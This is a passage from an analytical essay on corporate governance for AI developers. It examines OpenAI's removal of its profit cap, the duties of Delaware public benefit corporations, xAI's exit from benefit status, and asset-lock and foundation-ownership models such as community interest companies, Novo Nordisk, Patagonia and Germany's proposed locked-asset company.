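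Altman also argued in his letter that the cap had made sense when one company might dominate the field, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". By this reasoning, competition will hold down every company's profits, so a rule written for a near-monopoly is no longer needed.

Investors' insistence on ordinary shares suggests that some of them saw a real chance of profits above the cap, or at least expected to sell their shares to people who did. A cap they never expected to reach would have cost them almost nothing, so they would have had little reason to object to it.

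Critics regarded the cap as OpenAI's promise to share its profits with the public. In 2019 OpenAI had presented the cap as the way most of the value it created would benefit everyone, and the announcement offered no other way of sharing the profits. Not For Private Gain, a group that includes a former OpenAI employee, judged the outcome a loss for the public in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), unless the Foundation's new holdings were worth as much as its old ones. In an earlier open letter, the group had asked why safeguards that Altman called important before Congress in 2023 had become obstacles in 2024.

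OpenAI's best reply is that the nonprofit gets resources sooner. In *Built to benefit everyone*, published on the day of the exchange, board chair Bret Taylor wrote that the nonprofit now had a direct path to major resources "before AGI arrives". Under the cap, it would have had to wait until OpenAI had paid hundreds of billions of dollars to others. The critics are right about what OpenAI promised, but a charity could reasonably prefer a smaller claim that it can use now, depending on how much smaller it is.

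### Comparing the two bargains

Let V be the total value that OpenAI eventually has to divide among everyone with a claim on it, and let C be the sum of all the caps. Under the old bargain the nonprofit received V − C, or nothing if V was smaller than C. Under the new one it receives about 0.26V. The old bargain is worth more when

V − C > 0.26V

which simplifies to 0.74V > C, or V greater than about 1.35C.

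If C is $275 billion, Schizer's total, the two bargains are equal when V is about $372 billion. If the caps had grown by 20% ten times, C would be about $1.7 trillion and the break-even point about $2.3 trillion. The table gives the nonprofit's share in each case, in billions of dollars.

| Total value (V) | Old bargain, C = 275 | Old bargain after ten increases, C = 1,703 | New bargain, 26% |
|---|---|---|---|
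| 200 | 0 | 0 | 52 |
| 372 | 97 | 0 | 97 |
| 1,000 | 725 | 0 | 260 |
| 2,300 | 2,025 | 597 | 598 |
| 5,000 | 4,725 | 3,297 | 1,300 |

The new terms are better for the nonprofit if OpenAI is moderately successful, but the old terms are much better if it is enormously successful. The level of success at which the old terms become better depends heavily on the 20% rule. At a total value of $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $725 billion under the original caps, but nothing after ten increases under that rule.

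OpenAI's valuation at the time of the exchange was about $500 billion, above the first break-even point. With one 20% increase, C would have been $330 billion and the nonprofit's excess $170 billion, compared with the $130 billion in shares it received. But people who invested after early 2023 may also have had caps, and another $40 billion in caps would have erased the difference. OpenAI has not published those caps, so on this rough measure nobody outside the company can say whether the nonprofit got a fair price at the time. By June 2026 the valuation was $852 billion (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*), and the caps would have had to total more than $630 billion for the nonprofit to be better off under the new bargain.

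The formula assumes that V is the same under both bargains, but the higher valuation may partly be a result of the exchange. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout* explains how both sides could gain. If awkward governance holds a company's value down to $30 billion and a new structure would raise it to $100 billion, a nonprofit that accepts 40% of the new company gets $40 billion for an asset worth $30 billion. For OpenAI, the increase in value needed for the nonprofit to break even depends on what the business was worth under the old structure. With C at $275 billion, a business worth $400 billion would have to become about 20% more valuable, while one worth $1 trillion would have to become almost three times as valuable.

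Risk complicates the comparison in the other direction. Suppose OpenAI has a 90% chance of being worth $100 billion and a 10% chance of being worth $1 trillion. The average is $190 billion, well below C, so applying the formula to the average makes the old claim look worthless. But the claim pays $725 billion in the trillion-dollar case, so its average value is $72.5 billion, compared with $49.4 billion for 26% of the company. Greater uncertainty makes a claim on extreme outcomes more valuable. Such a claim is still a poor basis for running a charity, because it has a 90% chance of paying nothing.

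The Foundation can in principle sell its shares or borrow against them much sooner than it would have received the excess profit, which might have taken decades to arrive. A December 2026 Slashdot headline, *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), gives an idea of what the Foundation already holds, whereas under the cap it would not yet have received any payment.

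The formula also omits some of what the nonprofit owned before and after the exchange. Including the nonprofit's capped interest of $6.08 billion would lower the first break-even point slightly, from $372 billion to about $363 billion. The Foundation's warrant, a right to additional shares, matters more. It pays out if OpenAI Group's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, and it yields more shares the further the price has risen. This restores some of the claim on extreme success that the nonprofit gave up. OpenAI has described the extra shares as "significant" without saying how many there could be, so the bottom row of the table understates the new deal's value to the nonprofit by an unknown amount. New share sales can reduce the Foundation's 26% stake, just as new investors' caps would have added to C.

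### When a cap starts to cost something

A cap does not reduce investors' returns until the company has succeeded on a scale that few companies reach. An investor whose $10 million turns into $300 million receives the same amount as they would without a cap. The promise therefore required little sacrifice in 2019, when OpenAI had about 100 employees and no commercial products, and it let the company raise money that donors would not have given.

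The same feature makes a cap fragile. A cap becomes expensive for investors only when extreme success starts to look possible, because an uncapped share then sells for more than a capped one. By then the company may need much more of their money and have strong reasons to loosen the cap. OpenAI's 2023 terms allowed the limits to grow, and two years later the company abolished them, long before the nonprofit could have received any of the excess. OpenAI had left room for such changes in its 2019 announcement, warning that "we may update our implementation as the world changes".

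Investors and managers needed the nonprofit's approval to remove the caps, and its board approved the exchange unanimously after taking independent financial advice. The two attorneys general could also have objected, but they allowed the caps to be removed. Most of the conditions they set concerned control of the company and the safety of its products.

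## What a public benefit corporation must and need not do

When OpenAI gave up its profit caps in October 2025, it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, or PBC, the form Anthropic has had since 2021. Delaware created the form in 2013. Its rules, eight short sections of the state's corporation law, deal mainly with how directors make decisions and who may challenge those decisions. They don't require a company to spend any profit on its public benefit, and they don't limit the dividends it may pay.

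### The benefit and the balance

Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires a PBC's charter to state that the company is a PBC and to name at least one specific public benefit. Almost any benefit qualifies, because the law defines one as a positive effect, or a reduction in a negative one, on any group of people, organizations or interests, other than stockholders in their role as stockholders. *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy* (Chen and Mezzanotti, 2026) gives the example of Vital Farms, an egg and butter producer whose benefits include the ethical treatment of animals. Anthropic's benefit, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity, is very broad.

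Directors must then balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. For an AI company, the affected people might include its users, workers whose jobs its products replace, and the neighbors of its data centers. The law does not rank or weight these interests. OpenAI, however, accepted an arrangement that Delaware's attorney general said "requires primacy for safety and security", according to Delaware News (2025).

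A director who makes a balancing decision meets the duty if the decision was informed and disinterested, and was "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A challenger who cannot show that the directors were uninformed or had a conflict of interest must therefore prove that no sensible person would have agreed with them. The law professor Jens Dammann compares this protection to the business judgment rule, which makes it hard to sue the directors of an ordinary company.

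Two further rules protect directors. Owning the company's stock does not by itself count as a conflict of interest unless it would at an ordinary company, so a founder with billions of dollars in shares can usually vote on how much weight to give shareholders. If a director without a conflict fails to balance the required interests, the failure does not count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the charter says so. Those are the main breaches for which a Delaware charter cannot excuse directors from paying damages, so most directors who got the balance wrong would owe no damages.

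### What the form means for profit

A PBC follows ordinary corporate law except where the special rules for PBCs differ. Those rules do not cover dividends, so the board alone decides whether to declare one, as Ford's board did.

The PBC form gives directors more freedom to give the money away, but it does not oblige them to. The objection to Ford's plans is much weaker against a PBC, because its charter includes a purpose besides profit. Its directors can make a large gift to that purpose and say openly that they do not expect it to pay off, whereas careful directors at an ordinary company would have to describe the gift as good for business.

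If the invented company with $4 billion left after running costs were a PBC, its board could pay the whole sum to stockholders, spend it on computing or donate it to charity. In any single year, directors who had studied the question and could explain their choice would probably be able to defend any of the three. Donating everything year after year would be harder to defend, because the board would then seem to be ignoring the stockholders' financial interests.

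Paying all profit to stockholders every year would be easier to justify. The directors' duty covers the management of the whole company, so they can serve the benefit through its products and research without giving any money away. If the named benefit is the responsible development of AI, they can cite the company's existing work and distribute all its profit.

Some PBCs add a financial promise of their own. Lemonade, an insurance company, donates part of its revenue to social causes through a program called Giveback, but it could have become a PBC without the program. Delaware requires a PBC's stock certificates to state its status conspicuously, but an investor can't tell from that how much money, if any, the public will receive.

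### Reports to stockholders

At least once every two years, a PBC must give its stockholders a statement on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must include the board's objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, facts about the results, and an assessment of the company's success.

The board chooses the objectives and standards, and the company assesses itself against them. A company can commit in its charter or bylaws to issuing statements more often, publishing them or using an outside standard, but Delaware law requires none of these. Experts told the Associated Press that the mechanisms in Anthropic's filings give the company wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society.

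Researchers also have difficulty counting the companies that produce these statements, because a Delaware PBC can comply fully by showing them only to its stockholders. *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (Dammann, 2024) notes that J. Haskell Murray studied early benefit reports in 2015 and argued that states should impose stricter reporting requirements. Delaware has kept its two-year interval and still lets companies decide whether to publish their statements.

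### Who may sue over the balance

People outside the company cannot enforce its stated benefit, even if the charter names them as beneficiaries, because directors do not owe anyone a duty just for having an interest in that benefit. In Dammann's hypothetical example, a city could not sue a PBC whose stated benefit was the city's economic development, even if the company did nothing for it. The same applies to humanity as the intended beneficiary of OpenAI and Anthropic.

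Stockholders can sue only if they together own at least 2% of the company's shares on the day they file. If the shares trade on a national exchange, $2 million worth of stock is enough when that is less than 2%. Delaware has no such minimum for stockholders who sue on behalf of an ordinary company, according to Open Casebook.

Going public greatly lowers this threshold for the largest AI companies. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) reported that Anthropic was about to become the most valuable company with PBC status. At its June 2026 valuation of $965 billion, 2% of the company was worth about $19 billion, so only very large investors could have sued alone. After the listing, a stockholder needed $2 million in shares, or about 1/740,000 of the company at its late-November price. For OpenAI, which was still private,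 the threshold would have been about $25 billion at its reported November valuation.

The lower threshold for suing may not help humanity much. A stockholder who sues to make the company spend more on its benefit is often asking it to reduce the value of their own shares. Dammann observes that the stockholder may also have no financial loss to claim, since a company that neglects its benefit can still be very profitable. The threshold also applies to stockholders who think the directors have been too generous. The balancing duty includes stockholders' financial interests, so an investor could use it to attack a large donation.

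Courts have given directors little guidance on any of this. *The Future or Fancy?* (Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon, 2021) names the lack of case law on directors' duties as one of the form's main drawbacks. Five years later, Chen and Mezzanotti write that the law still does not specify how managers should strike the balance. Boards may like that freedom, but directors and their critics have no accepted example of a decision that went too far.

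### Adopting and dropping the status

A new company becomes a PBC by putting the required statements in its charter. An existing company becomes one by amending its charter, which requires approval from the board and from the holders of a majority of the outstanding shares. Dropping the status takes the same steps.

Becoming a PBC in Delaware used to be much harder, and in 2013 it required the approval of 90% of a company's shares. Stockholders who objected also had appraisal rights, meaning they could ask a court to set a fair value for their shares and have the company pay it. The legislature lowered the vote to two-thirds in 2015 and removed the special vote in 2020, leaving the simple majority that applies to most charter amendments. According to Chen and Mezzanotti, the lower thresholds applied to giving up PBC status as well as adopting it.

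The 2020 change made the form more attractive to unsure companies, because they could try it without needing the approval of two-thirds of their shares to leave. It also weakened their commitment to the stated benefit. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon argue that the greater freedom to abandon the status raises the questions of what value the statute provides and whether a publicly traded company can maintain the form's benefits.

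A company can restore the old protection by having its charter require a supermajority, meaning more than a simple majority, to give up PBC status. Dammann examined the charters of all 19 PBCs that had traded publicly by the end of 2023, excluding shell companies that had not yet bought a business, and found that only four had such a requirement. Thirteen of the other 15 charters used supermajorities to protect different provisions, so lawyers had not simply overlooked the option.

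Nine of the 19 companies had classes of stock with unequal voting rights, which usually keep control with the founders. This can protect a mission, but only as long as the founders support it. Dammann also compared the PBCs for which he had financial data with 340 ordinary companies of similar size and age. The PBCs' charters limited shareholder lawsuits just as much as the ordinary companies' charters did, and no PBC's charter made it easier for stockholders to enforce the public benefit.

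Dammann nevertheless thinks it is too early to tighten the law. The first PBC to list its shares, the education company Laureate, did so only in 2017, and most of the law firms involved in PBC listings had handled just one. Firms with more experience tended to write stronger commitments, so it is reasonable to expect better charters in future, provided clients ask for them. Even an experienced lawyer may write a weak charter for a founder who values the freedom to leave.

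### Certificates and other states' laws

People often confuse PBCs with B Corps. A B Corp is a company with a certificate from B Lab, a private nonprofit that assesses social and environmental performance. PBC status is a legal form and requires no certificate. Of Dammann's 19 companies, 12 either held a B Lab certificate or ran their operations through subsidiaries that did. B Lab's assessment is an outside check that Delaware law lacks, but it covers the company's record at the time and cannot bind later directors.

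Other states have their own versions of the form, many called "benefit corporations". Maryland passed the first such law in 2010, and Dammann counted 42 states, plus the District of Columbia, with one by the end of 2023. Some are considerably stricter than Delaware's. The table compares Delaware's law with Nevada's, as set out in Nevada Revised Statutes' *Benefit Corporations*.

| Rule | Delaware PBC | Nevada benefit corporation |
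|---|---|---|
| Purpose | At least one specific benefit | A general benefit to society and the environment; specific benefits are optional |
| Directors' duty | Balance three sets of interests | Consider a list of interests, including employees, customers and the environment |
| Report | At least every two years | Every year |
| Independent standard | Optional | Required for the report |
| Shareholder vote to drop the status | Majority of outstanding shares | Two-thirds of every class of shares |
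| Duty to the intended beneficiaries | None | None |

Nevada's voting rule is especially strong because every class of shares gets a vote, including classes that normally have none. A founder who holds all the voting stock would still need approval from two-thirds of every other class. Nevada is less strict about liability, since directors owe no damages for failing to pursue the benefit.

### xAI's exit

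Elon Musk's xAI is a useful test of how well a strict exit rule holds. Nevada's register lists the company's formation date as March 9, 2023 (SilverFlume, *Filing History*, 2023). According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, its stated purpose was to have a "material positive impact" on society and the environment. That wording comes from Nevada's definition of general public benefit, so xAI had promised nothing more specific than state law required of every benefit corporation.

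By May 2024, about 14 months after its formation, the company had given up the status. It did so while Musk was in litigation with OpenAI, and CNBC found the change in Nevada secretary of state records, MediaPost reports. The two-thirds rule evidently did not prevent it. A supermajority requirement protects a mission only when enough shareholders want to keep it, and investors in a young private company often invest because they trust its founder.

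xAI's exit from benefit corporation status attracted so little attention that people were still describing it as a benefit corporation a year later. In May 2025, Sam Altman defended OpenAI's own plans by calling the PBC "the standard for-profit structure for other AGI labs like Anthropic and X.ai", in a letter that Chen and Mezzanotti quote. Fortune (2025) also listed xAI among the AI companies that had chosen the form. Customers and employees who relied on the status could easily have missed the change too.

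When xAI dropped its status as a public benefit corporation, it gave up a duty to weigh society's interests and report on them each year. The status had never required the company to give the public any money.

### What investors make of it

The evidence suggests that a duty to people other than shareholders generally does not deter investors. Dorff and colleagues studied 295 Delaware PBCs that raised money between 2013 and 2019. Together they received more than $2.5 billion, much of it from conventional, profit-seeking venture capital firms, though their funding rounds were slightly smaller than those of ordinary startups. Consumer businesses raised more on average than other PBCs, which made the researchers wonder whether some were using the status mainly for marketing.

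Chen and Mezzanotti studied a much larger sample, all 5,588 Delaware corporations that had PBC status by the end of 2024. They found that 11.2% of PBC startups raised venture capital within three years of founding, compared with 5.6% of ordinary Delaware startups. The gap narrowed when they excluded companies that had converted to the form and compared startups founded in the same year, but PBCs were still about 50% more likely than average to get funding. The average PBC deal was also slightly larger, at $20.3 million compared with $18.8 million.

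Perhaps the best founders happen to like the form and investors tolerate it. To test this, the researchers looked at 372 companies that had converted to PBC status and raised venture capital. Nearly 80% of the conversions came in the same quarter as the first investment or later, when investors would usually have had the power to block them. So at least some investors must have been content with the change.

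Chen and Mezzanotti think investors back PBCs mainly because some of them care about social goals. Their best evidence comes from state laws that restrict public pension funds to considering only financial returns. Pension money supplies a large part of venture capital, and after a state passed such a law, the share of its venture deals that went to PBCs fell by 0.9 percentage points, from an average of 1.2%. If investors had backed PBCs purely because they expected higher profits, these laws should have made little difference.

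This is good evidence that investors respond to the label, but it does not show whether the label changes how a company behaves. Socially minded investors might choose PBCs for their stated goals, while others might accept them because the duty is so light. The researchers caution that nothing guarantees a PBC will operate differently from an ordinary company. Anthropic's record stock-market listing fits either explanation, since buyers got shares with uncapped returns.

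### When a bidder offers too much

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". A takeover bid is probably the clearest case, because the offer price shows the cost of refusing it.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, uses Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter as an example. In his view, even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate, they would have breached their fiduciary duties by refusing an offer far above what their advisers said the company was worth. "This is the situation that the public benefit charter is trying to avoid," he told the Associated Press.

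Directors of an ordinary company have some room to refuse a bid, because they can argue that the company will be worth more if it stays independent, and courts often defer to that judgment. That argument is harder to make in Gadinis's example, in which advisers value a company at $100 billion and a bidder offers $150 billion in cash. Directors who care only about shareholders would struggle to explain why those shareholders should give up $50 billion.

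The directors of a PBC could justify rejecting the higher bid if they decided that the bidder would release dangerous products or abandon the named benefit, and that preventing this was worth more than the extra $50 billion. If they had studied the offer properly and had no conflict of interest, the law would protect their decision unless no sensible person could agree with it. Nevada law more explicitly allows directors to consider a bidder's intentions and past conduct.

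A successful bidder often replaces the board, so directors who refuse a bid may be protecting their jobs as well as the mission. Chandler applied a stricter test to craigslist's defenses against eBay partly for that reason. If a court decided that wanting to stay in office made a PBC's directors interested parties, they would lose the protection that makes refusal safe. Delaware's special rules settle whether owning stock makes directors interested, but they do not address the wish to stay in office.

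PBC directors may also accept the offer. The form doesn't require them to reject a buyer who would harm the mission, and a board could reasonably conclude that $50 billion for its stockholders mattered more. If the board refused, the bidder could try to buy a majority of the shares directly from stockholders and elect a new board, unless someone else controls the choice of directors, as a trust does at Anthropic. The new board and the bidder's majority could then remove the PBC status. If the bidder bought every share, it could keep the status and ignore the public benefit, because no other stockholder would be left to sue.

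## Legal forms that lock profit or assets to a purpose

The board of a public benefit corporation may pay all the company's profit to stockholders, and the stockholders can vote to drop the public benefit. Some other legal forms prevent this with an asset lock, a rule that keeps profit and property with a stated purpose even when the company closes. Others give the shares to an owner that must spend its income on the purpose. Both methods reduce what a company can offer investors.

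### Britain's community interest company

A community interest company, or CIC, is a British limited company with a permanent asset lock. According to the government's *Community Interest Companies Guidance*, last updated in April 2025, a CIC must satisfy a regulator that a reasonable person might consider its activities to be for the benefit of a community. The community can be "the population as a whole", in the UK or abroad, so a company meant to benefit humanity could plausibly qualify. A CIC can dissolve or become a charity, but it cannot become an ordinary company.

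Under the asset lock, a CIC may sell an asset at full market value, because it receives equal value in return. Otherwise it may pass assets only to another asset-locked body, such as a charity, or use them to benefit the community. If it closes, shareholders get back only the capital they invested and any unpaid dividend.

The rules also cover some less obvious ways of taking money out. A CIC may buy back its shares only for what investors paid the company for them. Directors' pay must be reasonable, and the company must disclose it every year. Interest that depends on the company's performance cannot exceed 20% of the average amount outstanding on the loan. Overpaying a supplier would arguably breach the lock as well, since the company would get less than full value for its money.

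Some community interest companies (CICs) may pay dividends only to asset-locked bodies. Others may also pay private investors, up to a combined 35% of profits. With $4 billion left after running costs, the invented company could pay its investors at most $1.4 billion. The other $2.6 billion would have to stay in the business or go to the community, but the board could put all of it into computing because the legal form sets no date by which the community must receive any.

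The 35% rule is also looser than a return cap. CICs once had a second limit, which held each share's dividend to 20% of the amount paid for it. Muckle LLP's *CIC Regulator favours reform of dividend and interest caps* (2014) reports that the regulator recommended removing this limit after complaints that the asset lock was deterring investment. Only the 35% limit remains. Investors who had put in $5 billion could have received at most $1 billion a year under the old rule, but could now receive $35 billion a year from a company that made $100 billion.

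### Foundations that own companies

A founder can also keep the company in an ordinary legal form and give its shares to a charitable foundation, as at Carlsberg. This arrangement is common in Denmark and Germany, where foundations divide voting rights and profits in different ways.

| Company | Who holds the votes | Who has the claim on profit |
|---|---|---|
| Carl Zeiss | The Carl Zeiss Foundation | The same foundation |
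| Bosch | Mostly a separate trust company, with about 93% | Mostly a charitable foundation, with about 94% |
| Novo Nordisk | Mostly the Novo Nordisk Foundation, with about 77% | The foundation for about 28%, other shareholders for the rest |

The physicist Ernst Abbe set up the Zeiss foundation in 1889. It owns the optics company Zeiss and the glassmaker Schott, and its statute bars it from selling either, so neither company can sell its own shares to the public. Zeiss has instead raised outside money by listing its medical-technology subsidiary and keeping a majority of the shares.

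At Bosch, an engineering company, a charity has almost all the economic rights but no votes. The people who control the votes have almost no claim on the profit, so the size of the dividend makes little difference to them personally. They can reinvest as much as they think the business needs.

Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy, has the arrangement best suited to raising capital. Its foundation holds shares with extra votes, while ordinary investors trade the remaining shares on the stock market. In late 2025, after a dispute in which most of the independent directors resigned, the foundation used its voting majority to make its own chair the chair of the company. But the foundation receives only about 28% of the dividends Novo Nordisk pays. The OpenAI Foundation similarly controls OpenAI's board and owns about a quarter of the shares.

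### How foundation-owned companies perform

Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has studied the performance of foundation-owned companies in Denmark with several co-authors. Thomsen and Rose (2004) found that foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange did no worse than other listed companies in share returns or accounting profit. Economists had reason to expect them to do badly, because they have no owner whose own money is at stake and who therefore has a strong reason to watch the managers.

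In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and Kuhn (2018) studied a broader set of Danish companies and found that those owned by foundations survived longer, borrowed less, and changed their owners and managers less often. Hansmann, who developed the contract-failure theory of nonprofits, and Thomsen analyzed data from 2003 to 2008 on 113 Danish foundations and their companies. They found that companies tended to perform better when the foundation's leaders kept more distance from the company's managers, for example by having separate boards.

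These results are encouraging, but they do not show that foundation ownership makes a company last. Founders usually wait until a company has succeeded before giving it to a foundation, so the foundation-owned group starts with unusually strong businesses. Researchers can compare companies of similar size, age and industry, but they cannot easily measure a founder's skill or the quality of a product.

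The ownership rules themselves may also explain some of the longer survival of foundation-owned companies. If a foundation may not sell its company, the company cannot disappear in a takeover, even if a buyer would run it better. Low debt makes bankruptcy less likely under any owner. To isolate the effect of foundation ownership, researchers would need something like a change in the law that pushed some companies into it but not similar ones.

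The studies are evidence against the claim that a company needs profit-seeking owners to compete. They provide less evidence about whether the public benefits, because a company can last and make a profit while paying its foundation very little.

### The American limit and Newman's Own

American founders have mostly been unable to copy the Danish model. Since 1969, federal tax law has generally limited a private foundation, together with its donors and other insiders, to 20% of a company's voting stock. A private foundation is a charity typically funded by one family or company. A foundation given a larger stake usually has five years to sell the excess, and the tax authorities can allow five more. If it keeps the excess, it owes a tax of 10% of the excess's value, and eventually 200%. Congress set the limit because it worried that wealthy families were using foundations to keep control of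 their companies while charities received little.

The rule applied to Newman's Own, a food company that the actor Paul Newman founded to give all its profits to charity. His foundation received the company after he died in 2008 and faced a deadline in 2018 to sell most of it. In February of that year, Congress created an exception. It applies only if the foundation holds all of the company's voting stock and did not buy any of it. The company must also pay its entire net operating income to the foundation within 120 days of the end of each tax year.

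The exception contains a legal definition of excess profit, which it calls net operating income. This is what remains after the company's costs, taxes and "a reasonable reserve for working capital and other business needs". The word "reasonable" gives the tax authorities grounds to challenge a company that keeps too much, whereas an ordinary board's promise does not, but it sets no specific limit. Congress wrote the exception with a salad dressing company in mind, and an AI developer could argue that $3.5 billion for next year's computing was a business need.

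Two other conditions would be hard for an AI company to meet. The foundation must receive all the net operating income, so nothing would be left for outside investors. Major donors to the foundation and their family members also may not work for the company or sit on its board, so founders who gave their AI company to a foundation under this exception would have to leave the company.

### Patagonia's two owners

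Patagonia, a Californian outdoor clothing company, found a way around the 20% rule. In September 2022 its founder, Yvon Chouinard, and his family gave the company away. Inside Philanthropy's *How the Head of Holdfast Collective Is Giving Away Patagonia’s Profits* values it at $3 billion. In *Earth is now our only shareholder* (2022), Chouinard wrote that he had considered selling Patagonia and donating the money, but could not be sure a new owner would keep its values. He thought listing it on the stock market would have been a disaster.

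The family divided the company between two new owners. The Patagonia Purpose Trust received all the voting stock, which is 2% of the shares. A purpose trust serves a stated aim instead of named beneficiaries, and this one exists to protect the company's mission. It must approve the choice of directors and any change to the charter. The other 98% of the shares, which carry no votes, went to the Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that funds environmental causes. Holdfast is a 501(c)(4) organization, a type of nonprofit that may also support political candidates. The 20% rule does not cover such organizations, but donors cannot deduct their gifts from taxable income.

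Each year Patagonia pays out its excess profit as a dividend, nearly all of it to Holdfast. Chouinard defines excess profit as the money the company makes "after reinvesting in the business", where reinvestment includes whatever the company wants to save for unforeseen events such as a pandemic. Under the same flexible threshold, the hypothetical AI company had no excess profit.

Patagonia had nevertheless paid out $180 million in dividends by November 2025, according to SGB Media. The first dividend, in 2022, was $50 million, according to a *New York Times* article quoted in Organikos' *Investing Patagonia’s Proceeds In Conservation* (2024). *Patagonia founder Yvon Chouinard says he’s ‘working harder than an 87-year-old should’* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that Holdfast had committed more than $142 million to projects by November 2025, including the protection of millions of acres of land.

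The payments average roughly $60 million a year. In *Kicking off its next 50 years* (2022), Patagonia had projected about $100 million a year, "depending on the health of the business". The shortfall did not break a promise, because Patagonia never guaranteed a minimum. But outsiders have little to check the dividend against. Patagonia (2025) notes that, as a private company, it has never had to report to the public each year, and its first full report came three years after the transfer.

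Patagonia also gives 1% of its sales to environmental groups. This older commitment is now in the charter, and the company cannot change it without the trust's approval. It is easier to check than the dividend, and the company owes the money even in a year without profit.

The Chouinards gave up their claim on the profit but kept a large say in how much of it the company pays out. They choose and oversee the trust's leaders and also guide Holdfast's giving. When Fortune (2022) asked who would decide on future directors, the company repeated that the family would guide the trust. Patagonia (2026) announced that Chouinard's daughter Claire had become chair of the board, whose 11 members now include four Chouinards. Holdfast would receive any increase in the dividend but has no vote on its size.

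Even so, Patagonia's promise is stronger than the same promise from a company with ordinary investors. If Patagonia spends its profit on a new warehouse and the business becomes more valuable, 98% of the gain belongs to Holdfast. Holdfast receives the money later, but reinvestment doesn't divert it to private shareholders.

Patagonia could adopt this structure because one family owned the whole company and did not need to sell shares. Clothing also costs far less to develop than AI models, so the company regularly has more money than it needs.

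### Germany's planned company with locked assets

The German government wants to let companies lock their assets without using a foundation, through a *Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (company with locked assets). The idea goes back to an academic draft from 2020, according to Deloitte Legal's *The company with asset lock*. The governing parties promised it in their coalition agreement, and the justice and finance ministries outlined it in February 2026 in their *Rahmenkonzept für eine Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen*.

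The ministries propose that such a company may never distribute its profits or assets, and that its members may never vote to remove the lock. Members who leave would get back at most what they put in. If the company closed, any assets left after it had paid its debts and its departing members would go to another company of the same kind or to the state. Members could not sell or bequeath their membership, which would prevent an investor from buying the company. An outside auditing association would check compliance.

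To stop people from evading the lock, the ministries would also ban payments that depend on the company's success. The ban would cover bonuses for the managing board and loans whose interest rises with profit. Interest and pay could not exceed the usual rates.

This ban has drawn most of the criticism. In *Neue Rechtsform „Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen“ praxistauglich gestalten und zügig einführen*, the Green members of parliament Beck, Tesfaiesus and colleagues (2026) support the new form and cite Thomsen's 2018 study in its favor. But they argue that startups need profit-linked finance, and that the lock is safe as long as funders get no votes. They also oppose the ministries' plan to tax the company's assets periodically in place of inheritance tax. The German Bar Association (Deutscher Anwaltverein) has more basic doubts. In *Bedenken und Forderungen zum Rahmenkonzept zur Einführung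 einer Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (2026), it warns of harder financing, poor use of capital and the dangers of a permanent guarantee.

The Greens make a reasonable case for allowing profit-linked finance, but such finance would weaken the lock. A lender entitled to half of all future profit would have much the same claim as a shareholder. Parliament could allow such loans but limit the total return on each, which would resemble OpenAI's original profit cap.

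In July 2026 the Greens were still urging the government to present a bill. In early November, *Neue Rechtsform für Unternehmensnachfolge* (2026), a press release from a critic of the new legal form, still described it as a government plan.

The proposal is mainly meant to help owners of family businesses pass them on. According to Beck and colleagues, 42% of the 417 family businesses in a 2021 survey could imagine using such a form. The form would tie money to the company, but not necessarily to a public purpose. The ministries are considering whether to require one. Without that requirement, an AI developer could comply by spending all its profit on larger models. The ministries would also bar payouts to third parties, so they would need to clarify whether the company could make large donations.

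### Raising money for AI under a lock

A CIC can be a public limited company, so in principle an AI developer could use the form and still sell shares widely. The 35% limit would lower the price of those shares. Suppose investors would pay $100 billion for the whole invented company as an ordinary business. If it became a CIC and spent the other 65% of its profit on its community, its shares would be worth about $35 billion in total. To raise $5 billion, it would have to sell about 14% of its shares instead of 5%.

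A company that investors already value very highly might be able to bear this. Anthropic raised about $119.5 billion in November 2026 from its listing and private share sales, and was worth roughly $1.5 trillion at its late-November share price. If the 35% rule had cut that value to $525 billion, raising the same sum would have required selling about 23% of the company instead of 8%. But existing shareholders would have lost close to $1 trillion in value, and they would hardly have agreed to that. A developer would therefore have to adopt the lock at the start, when it has no revenue and investors can easily choose a competitor without one. It would also struggle to hire researchers who expect to be paid partly in shares.

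Foundation ownership is easier to combine with outside investment, but the foundation's share of the profit shrinks each time the company sells new shares to investors. Suppose a foundation owns all of an AI company, and the company sells new shares worth a quarter of its existing value. The foundation's stake falls to 80%. After three such rounds it is 51%, and after six it is 26%. The foundation can still keep all the votes if the company sells only non-voting shares.

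Investors have accepted companies whose control is locked to a purpose. They buy Novo Nordisk shares even though they cannot outvote its foundation, and they bought into OpenAI while its nonprofit kept control. OpenAI's investors resisted a limit on their returns much more strongly. An AI developer can therefore probably lock its control to a purpose at a modest cost, but locking most of its profit would cost far more.

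A founder could still protect part of the profit by writing a minimum stake for the foundation into the charter. If the foundation had to keep 25% of the company, each time the company sold $30 billion of new shares to investors, it would have to give the foundation another $10 billion of shares for free. Investors would pay less for their shares to allow for this, but they could calculate the cost before buying.

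## A nonprofit that owns part of the company

Since October 28, 2025, the OpenAI Foundation has had both a financial stake in OpenAI Group and control of its board. The stake consists of ordinary shares, about 26% of the company at the start, and a right to receive more. Control comes from a special class of stock, OpenAI Class N, which lets the Foundation choose OpenAI Group's directors. The Foundation could sell every ordinary share and still appoint the board. (Anthropic uses the same label, Class N, for ordinary stock without votes.)

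| Interest | What it gives the Foundation | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shares | A share of OpenAI's value, through sales or any future dividends | Sales by the Foundation, or new shares that OpenAI sells to investors |
| Right to further shares | More shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years | A smaller rise, which would leave it worthless |
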